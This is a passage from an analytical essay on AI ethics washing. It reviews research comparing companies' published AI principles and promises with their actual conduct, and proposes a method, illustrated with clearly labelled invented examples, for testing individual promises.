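Companies can reasonably publish principles before anyone has agreed on how to measure them. One of Ali's interviewees said that neither the law nor research was clear about fairness, which made it hard to win support for specific measures. A general principle at least gives staff something to cite. According to Deng and colleagues, many practitioners in the US and UK first learned about AI ethics through company policies and public discussion. If companies had waited for settled standards, those practitioners might have had less guidance.

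Some of the best work may also never become public. A few of Ali's interviewees described mandatory impact assessments that sent sensitive products to a committee for approval. If the committee blocks a product, the public may never learn about it, whereas a harmful product that gets through may make the news. The public record therefore probably contains too few successes. A lack of public evidence shouldn't be treated as failure, but companies can't expect much credit for work that nobody can check. They could let an outside auditor confirm that the committee exists and has blocked products, without naming the products.

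A company may also change a promise because it has learned something. HireVue dropped its human review of short answers after analysing the effects. If it had publicly promised that review, it would have had to choose between keeping its promise and dropping a step it no longer thought was helping. A company that changes a promise for this reason should be able to publish the evidence that changed its mind and keep the old promise online for comparison. New evidence should also sometimes lead to stricter promises, so learning is a less convincing explanation if every revision makes the company's work easier.

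### The critics' best case

*Ethics as an escape from regulation* (Wagner, 2018) objects to companies and governments that treat ethics as an easy alternative to law, though it accepts that many people who work on technology ethics take it seriously. It describes a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team who kept stressing at a conference how ethical the company was. DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, which the speaker blamed on the British government.

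Wagner also criticised the European Commission's plan to base AI ethics guidelines on the EU's charter of fundamental rights, because people already had those rights and turning them into guidelines could make them seem optional. The Commission had threatened stricter rules without specifying what would trigger them. Wagner feared that it would act only after companies had violated the guidelines often and publicly.

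The EU has since passed its AI Act, so the guidelines did not prevent regulation. They may still have delayed or weakened it, but this would be very hard to show without knowing what legislators would have done otherwise.

Wagner proposes six minimum criteria for taking an ethics framework seriously:

1. Early and regular participation by the people it affects
2. A mechanism for independent outside oversight
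3. Openness about how and why people made decisions
4. A stable, justified list of standards
5. No use of ethics as a substitute for fundamental or human rights
6. A clear account of how the commitments relate to the law, including what happens if they conflict

A company that met all six criteria would be much easier to hold to account than most. But none of the criteria requires measuring how a system affects people, so the company could still have a policy that everyone follows but that doesn't work.

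Critics also worry about who pays for research on AI ethics. In *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics*, Parviainen describes a market in which large technology companies act as buyers and university ethics labs as suppliers. This gives readers a reason to check who funded a study, though funding alone doesn't make its findings wrong.

In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) criticises both ethics washing and ethics bashing, which means dismissing ethics itself because companies misuse it. Bietti thinks people who do this mistake moral philosophy for public relations, treat it as an alternative to politics, or reject it as ivory-tower theorising. Moral philosophy can also help people judge whether self-regulation is acceptable in the first place. In Amsterdam, for example, the advocates who said the city should not run its welfare experiment at all were making an ethical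 argument. In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, Harcourt (2026) adds that criticising AI can let people avoid their own responsibility for the values these systems embody.

The two cases are partly compatible, since principles might help a company's engineers while its lobbyists use them to argue against a law. Companies also differ. Taylor and Dencik (2020), in *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, interviewed people in industry, activists and scholars, and found considerable variation in how firms use ethics. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through*, studied 17 multinationals through 359 interviews and found that companies under identical pressure separated policy from practice for different reasons, some intentionally and others without a plan.

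To prove deliberate ethics washing, an investigator would need to know what a company's leaders believed when they made the promise. Internal documents can help. METR compared Anthropic's public and private risk reports and found that the company had told the public less than it knew about how close it was to a threshold. This is evidence of selective disclosure, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic adopted its safety policy for show.

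### Gaps that the test creates

Sometimes a promise and a test appear to conflict because they cover different things. In an invented example, a company promises in June 2026 that version 3 of its CV-screening tool will have an impact ratio of at least 0.8 for women applying for engineering jobs. A researcher then reports a ratio of 0.70. The table shows four reasons the company may not have broken its promise.

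| Mismatch | What the researcher tested | A similar problem in a real case |
|---|---|---|
| Different version | Version 2, which one employer still used | Google and its critics disagreed about which model Deep Think ran on |
| Wrong date | Decisions from 2025, before the promise | IBM published its principles a year after *Gender Shades* tested its software |
| Narrower scope | Applicants for sales jobs | Meta's numerical targets covered advertisements for housing but not jobs |
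| Unrepresentative test | Invented CVs, half of them with a gap in employment | One New York auditor used randomly generated scores |

Practice can also seem to break a promise when a critic holds a company to one it has publicly withdrawn. The withdrawal may deserve criticism, but the company has not broken a promise that is still in force.

The unrepresentative test is the hardest to judge. Suppose the tool advances 50% of men, with or without an employment gap, but 45% of women without a gap and 25% of women with one. In the researcher's test, half of the women's CVs have a gap, so the tool advances 35% of them, and the impact ratio is 35/50, or 0.70.

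| Share of women with an employment gap | Women advanced | Impact ratio | Meets the promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 0.86 | Yes |
| 25% | 40% | 0.80 | Just |
| 30% | 39% | 0.78 | No |
| 50% (the researcher's test) | 35% | 0.70 | No |

The company has kept its promise if no more than a quarter of its real female applicants have a gap in their CVs, but nobody can learn that share from invented CVs. Women with a gap advance at half the rate of men with one, which is a serious finding whether or not the company has kept its promise.

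A company that updates its software every month could also dismiss every audit as out of date, using the mismatch between the audited and current versions as an excuse. Its objection would be much more convincing if it published results from the same test on the new version.

### Does legal liability help?

Ali's interviewees agreed that regulation would make executives take AI ethics more seriously, especially if it came with fines. Deng and colleagues report that ethics staff already use existing and expected laws to win money and support. Deng and colleagues also found four surveys that compared practitioners' priorities, in which privacy, an area with well-established laws, ranked first. Baldwin and colleagues found that familiarity with governance initiatives, particularly the EU's AI Act, was the strongest predictor of familiarity with ethics principles. People who care about ethics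 may be more likely to read about the law, so this doesn't show that the law taught them the principles.

All this is stronger evidence that law affects attention and budgets than that it leads companies to keep more promises. Deng and colleagues describe a few studies of finance, human resources and healthcare, where privacy or discrimination laws already applied. In these studies, organisations often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely gave staff the support or expertise to do it well.

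Liability can also lead companies to follow procedures that achieve little. Deng and colleagues cite legal research showing that US employers responded to vague discrimination laws by expanding their human resources procedures. Courts could treat these procedures as evidence of care even when the employers' practices had not changed. Other researchers later found a similar pattern in privacy. In these cases, the law may have led staff to follow policies instead of ignoring them, but with little effect.

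Clearer rules might help. Interviewees wanted legal standards because engineers kept asking them for a number, but a fixed numerical threshold for fairness could suit some products badly and cause new harm, according to the policy brief from those interviews. A regulator could instead require each company to choose a measure suited to its product and justify the choice before testing.

There is little direct evidence on whether liability makes companies write weaker promises. They have an obvious reason to do so, and some recent documents are consistent with this. OpenAI wrote its governance framework partly to comply with SB 53, and promised risk tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". But it might have chosen the same words without the law, because it was unsure how to measure the risks. SB 53's penalties are also small for a company of OpenAI's size, so they may have had little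 effect on its wording or conduct.

Researchers could test this by comparing policies from before and after a law took effect, at companies it covers and companies it doesn't. Suppose the share of commitments with firm wording falls from 60% to 45% at the covered companies, and from 50% to 45% at the others. The law might explain the extra fall of ten percentage points, if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That is a big assumption for SB 53, because it covers the largest developers, which differ from smaller ones in many other ways.

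The researchers would also need to check what the companies did. A company that replaces "we will test every model" with "we will test models where appropriate" may stop breaking its promise without running any more tests.

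## Do organisations that say more about ethics behave better?

Nobody knows yet, because no published study seems to have measured how much a large number of organisations say about ethics, tested their AI systems by the same method, and compared the two. Deng and colleagues could not have found such a study among their 161 papers, because they included only research involving people who work on AI in industry. But several studies do compare what companies say about AI with events or with the companies' actions.

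### Warnings and incidents

Companies listed in the US must tell investors, in regulatory filings, about risks that could affect an investment decision. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 AI incidents to these filings. They sorted both the incidents and the warnings into 24 types of risk, then checked whether a company that built or used the system had warned about that type beforehand. The company had done so in 45% of cases. In 50%, it did not mention that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing.

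Companies had already disclosed the relevant risk to investors for 62% of system failures, such as false answers and security flaws, but for only 1% of harms to society, such as disinformation. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the figures were 66% and zero, even though its AI principles had promised that its AI would "be socially beneficial". This doesn't mean Alphabet broke that promise, because the filings are for investors and Alphabet may have judged that harm to society would cost it little.

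The study can't show whether companies that say more have fewer incidents, because every company in it had at least one. Over time, the matched incidents roughly doubled, from about 50 a quarter in 2021 to about 95 in the first half of 2026, while companies also began to disclose many more types of risk. The most likely reason for both increases is that companies were using much more AI.

Incidents also rarely changed what companies said. Only 23 of the 1,901 led a company to revise an existing warning to mention the technology, product or harm involved. The sample leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

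### Talk and hiring

Finance researchers use "AI washing" to mean exaggerated or false claims about investing in AI. These claims are not about ethics, but they raise the same question of whether what organisations say predicts what they do.

*AI Washing* (Li, 2025) studied 721 US companies outside the technology industry from 2016 to 2024. Li measured how much managers talked about their own AI work on quarterly calls with investors, then used employees' CVs to estimate the share of jobs that involved AI. Companies that talked more about AI later had more AI staff. But when Li compared each company with itself over time, those that started talking more about AI did not then hire more people to work on it.

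The first result probably arose because companies that talked about AI tended to be larger and to have more cash, so they could also afford more AI staff. That result alone does not show that talk was a reliable sign of investment.

Li also found that, after ChatGPT's release, talk about AI rose more at companies whose chief executives had the most to gain from a higher share price than at those whose chief executives had the least. The difference was about 0.9 standard deviations, while the difference in AI staffing was at most 0.07. This is consistent with deliberate exaggeration, though some companies may have bought AI services instead of hiring. Before 2019, however, talk about AI did predict later AI staffing.

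*Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) found that Chinese industries with more AI washing later produced fewer high-quality inventions. Industries differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence that AI washing was the cause.

A company's silence can mislead too. *Caught up in the AI rat race* describes "AI hushing", in which companies understate their AI investments to keep information from competitors. A company might also understate its safety work.

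### Principles and costly decisions

In *Ethical AI Development*, Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022) asked AI start-ups whether they had ever given anything up because of their ethics principles. Of the 160 start-ups in the main analysis, 93 had principles. Because of those principles, 37 said they had turned down business, 33 had stopped using some training data and 10 had dismissed an employee. More than half of the start-ups with principles reported at least one of these actions.

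This is some of the best evidence that principles can affect conduct, but it has no comparison group. Only start-ups with principles got these questions, and a start-up without any might also refuse to work for the police. The companies reported on their own conduct, and only 6% of those contacted replied, so the ones that took ethics seriously may have been more likely to answer.

George Washington University's *Researchers Find Major Gaps Between AI Company Rhetoric and Responsible AI Reality* (2025) describes a study that compared four chatbot companies' websites and technical documents with how their chatbots behaved in conversation. It reports a "striking disconnect" between the companies' words and actions. Four companies are too few to show whether those that said more behaved better or worse.

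### Why a simple correlation fails

Large companies publish more about ethics, use more AI and attract more auditors. In an invented example, 100 large companies have 50 AI systems each, and 100 small companies have five each. Eighty of the large companies and 20 of the small ones publish ethics principles. The principles have no effect on how the systems perform, and 2% of systems have a serious fault whatever the company's size. Auditors test half of the large companies' systems and a tenth of the small companies' systems.

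| | Companies with principles | Companies without |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty systems per company | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| Faults found by auditors, per company | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Share of tested systems with a fault | 2% | 2% |

Dividing the number of faults in audit reports by the number of systems tested gives a fair comparison of companies' behaviour, but only because these auditors chose systems at random within each company. Without that division, companies with principles would appear to behave almost four times as badly as those without.

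Auditors seldom choose systems at random. A regulator may investigate after a complaint, which makes the audited systems look worse than the rest. A company that volunteers for an audit can offer a system it expects to pass. HireVue, for example, chose the use case for its own audit. The same companies could therefore look careless or careful depending on who started the audits.

Companies that publish principles also differ from others in ways that could affect their conduct. Ahmed and Jia (2024), in *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*, looked for principles at more than 8,700 AI companies and found only 125 sets of them. Companies that advertised more jobs for AI researchers were more likely to have principles. Ahmed and Jia argue that AI scientists tend to favour such principles and are scarce enough for employers to listen to them. If companies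 with principles had safer systems, their scientists could be the reason for both the principles and the safety.

Business partners could have a similar effect. In the start-up survey, start-ups that shared data with a large technology firm were 23 percentage points more likely to have principles and 23 points more likely to have turned down business because of them. The large firm may have influenced the start-up, or it may have preferred partners that already cared about ethics.

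Comparing ethics statements with conduct is circular if conduct is measured with a disclosure score, because such scores reward companies for publishing. *When AI Disclosure Intensifies* (2026), for example, relates what US companies disclose about AI to what they disclose about governance risks. This can show how companies write, but neither variable measures their conduct.

### Did signing early make a difference?

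Wang and colleagues found that the seven companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 scored 69% on average, while the eight that signed that September scored 45%. It is hard to tell whether signing earlier led companies to do more or whether the companies that signed first were already doing more, which would be a selection effect.

Selection is the more likely explanation for the 24-point gap. By the cut-off at the end of 2024, the July group had had about 17 months to act and the September group more than 15, so the extra time can hardly account for it. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the July group's existing business practices fit the commitments better.

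Inflection signed in July but scored only 37%, below the September average. The other six July signatories, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, averaged 74%. One company can't establish a selection effect, but Inflection's low score is what we would expect if the July group's lead came from those six companies and not from the signing date.

The scores may include work that companies did before they made the promise. Part of the search covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, so a company that signed in July could have earned points for something it published that March.

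Researchers could estimate the effect of signing by scoring each company's publications from before July 2023 and comparing the change since then with the change at similar companies that never signed. This would still measure the effect on disclosure, not safety.

### What climate research adds

Climate promises are easier to check than AI ethics promises because emissions have a standard unit, tonnes of carbon dioxide. If a company promises to cut its emissions by 20%, anyone with reliable figures can check whether it did. Fairness and safety have no equivalent unit, so climate results can only suggest what might be true of AI.

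Studies of this question reach different conclusions. Dzieliński, Eugster and colleagues (2024), in *Do firms walk the climate talk?*, examined investor calls at 4,921 companies. Companies that talked about climate more than their ordinary characteristics would predict tended to cut their emissions later. What a company says can therefore help predict what it will do.

Research on banks is mixed. *Walking the Talk?* (2025) surveyed 644 bank chief executives and heads of credit in 33 low- and middle-income countries. Banks that had signed international climate initiatives had greener lending practices, and their borrowers were more likely to make green investments. But environmentally minded businesses preferred to borrow from those banks, so some borrowers might have made the same investments anyway. An article published by ECGI, a corporate governance institute, reports that banks which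 overemphasise the environment in their reports lend no more to green companies and are more likely to lend to polluting ones.

Both findings could be true, since one concerns banks that joined an initiative and the other concerns how much banks write. Joining an initiative may also require more of a bank than adding a page to its annual report. *How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives, Corporate Emissions* (Leippold, Bingler and colleagues, 2022) examined 14,584 annual reports and found that voluntary disclosure frameworks still left room for cheap talk. This is a reason to measure specific AI ethics promises separately from the total amount of text.

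Companies may also have little to lose by failing to meet their commitments. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies with emissions targets for 2020. Announcing a target improved a company's environmental ratings and media coverage, but missing it brought no detectable penalty on average. The media covered only three of the 88 known failures, and all three companies had admitted the failure in their own reports.

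### How to match a promise to a test

A more reliable comparison starts with individual promises.

1. Save a dated copy of every relevant document and extract each promise once, even if the company repeats it. Have two people do this separately, and record how firm each promise is.
2. Rewrite each promise as a claim that evidence could prove wrong. If this is impossible without inventing most of the content, mark the promise as untestable.
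3. Name the system, its version, the organisation using it and the dates the promise covers. Discard evidence that doesn't match.
4. Choose the measure, the threshold and the smallest acceptable sample before seeing any results. Use the company's own definitions where it gives them, and otherwise explain the choice and test a reasonable alternative.
5. Collect the evidence and give the company a chance to correct mistakes or supply missing records.
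6. Record the promise as kept, broken or undetermined, with the reason.

"Undetermined" should cover weak evidence as well as missing evidence. If a promise sets a numerical threshold, a researcher could call it kept or broken only when the whole margin of error falls on one side of that threshold.

Larkfield, an invented company, sells hiring software. The researcher examines its conduct in 2025, and the table shows four of its promises.

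| Promise | Claim to test | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We test every model for bias before release" | Each model released in 2025 has a bias test dated before its release | Dated tests for all four models | Kept |
| "Our CV screener meets the four-fifths rule for women" | The impact ratio at one named employer is at least 0.8 | The screener advances 1,000 of 2,000 men and 720 of 2,000 women | Broken |
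| "Our CV screener meets the four-fifths rule for applicants over 40" | The same, by age | The employer doesn't record applicants' ages | Undetermined |
| "We put people first" | None | None | Untestable |

The ratio for women is 0.72, with a 95% interval from about 0.67 to 0.77. The whole interval is below 0.8, so the researcher can record a broken promise with some confidence. This result is for one employer, and the ratio at another could be different.

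### Forty promises, several headlines

Larkfield has made 40 promises, of which 28 are testable. The researcher finds that it kept 10 of the testable promises and broke 6, but can't determine whether it kept the other 12. The total kept could therefore be anywhere from 10 to 22 of the 28.

| Treatment of the undetermined promises | Calculation | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as broken | 10 of 28 | 36% |
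| Leave them out | 10 of 16 | 63% |
| Count them as kept | 22 of 28 | 79% |

Larkfield verifiably kept 36% of its testable promises, which is nearly two-thirds of the 16 that anyone could check. A critic could cite the first figure and the company the second, using the same evidence. If those 16 results are right, the true share lies between 36% and 79%, depending on how many of the unchecked promises Larkfield kept. This range isn't a margin of error, and the middle of it is no more likely than the ends.

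More evidence would narrow the range. If Larkfield opened its records and the researcher found four more promises kept and two more broken, the range would shrink to 50–71%.

Leaving out the undetermined promises rewards secrecy. If Larkfield had hidden the evidence on all six broken promises, the researcher would have counted 10 kept, none broken and 18 undetermined, and the company's score would have risen from 63% to 100%. Counting undetermined promises as broken removes this incentive, but it includes failures that nobody has established. Some of the evidence may be missing for innocent reasons, as with null compliance in New York.

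How the researcher treats undetermined promises can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a competitor also made 28 testable promises, and has kept 14, broken 12 and left 2 undetermined. Larkfield leads 63% to 54% if the researcher leaves out the undetermined promises, but trails 36% to 50% if they count as broken. The ranges of possible scores overlap, so the evidence can't show which company kept more of its promises.

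The emissions targets are a real example of the same problem. Of the 1,041 companies, 633 reported meeting their targets, 88 failed, and 320 stopped reporting on their targets. The share that succeeded was therefore between 61% and 92%, depending on how many of those 320 met their targets. Excluding them gives 88%.

Jiang and colleagues could check some of the companies that reported no result, because those with targets for total emissions had still disclosed their emissions. About 63% of the companies they could check would have missed their targets, compared with 12% of the companies that reported a result. Some had replaced the old target with a more ambitious one, so a missing result didn't always mean failure. But leaving these companies out would make the whole group look much more successful than it was. Undetermined AI promises may not follow the same pattern, but it would be risky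 to assume that companies kept them as often as the promises outsiders can check.

The share of promises kept also leaves out how much a company promised and how important each promise was. Larkfield could raise its score by promising only to publish an annual report. The 12 untestable promises don't affect the score, so the researcher should report them separately, along with the full list of results.

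To learn whether companies that say more about ethics behave better, researchers would also have to study companies that promised nothing. Those companies have no promises to check, so researchers would need to give every company the same test. For hiring software, they could draw a random sample of products, record what each developer had promised, and send the same pairs of CVs to every product. They could then compare developers of similar size and repeat the test a year later to see whether those that had made new promises improved more than the rest.
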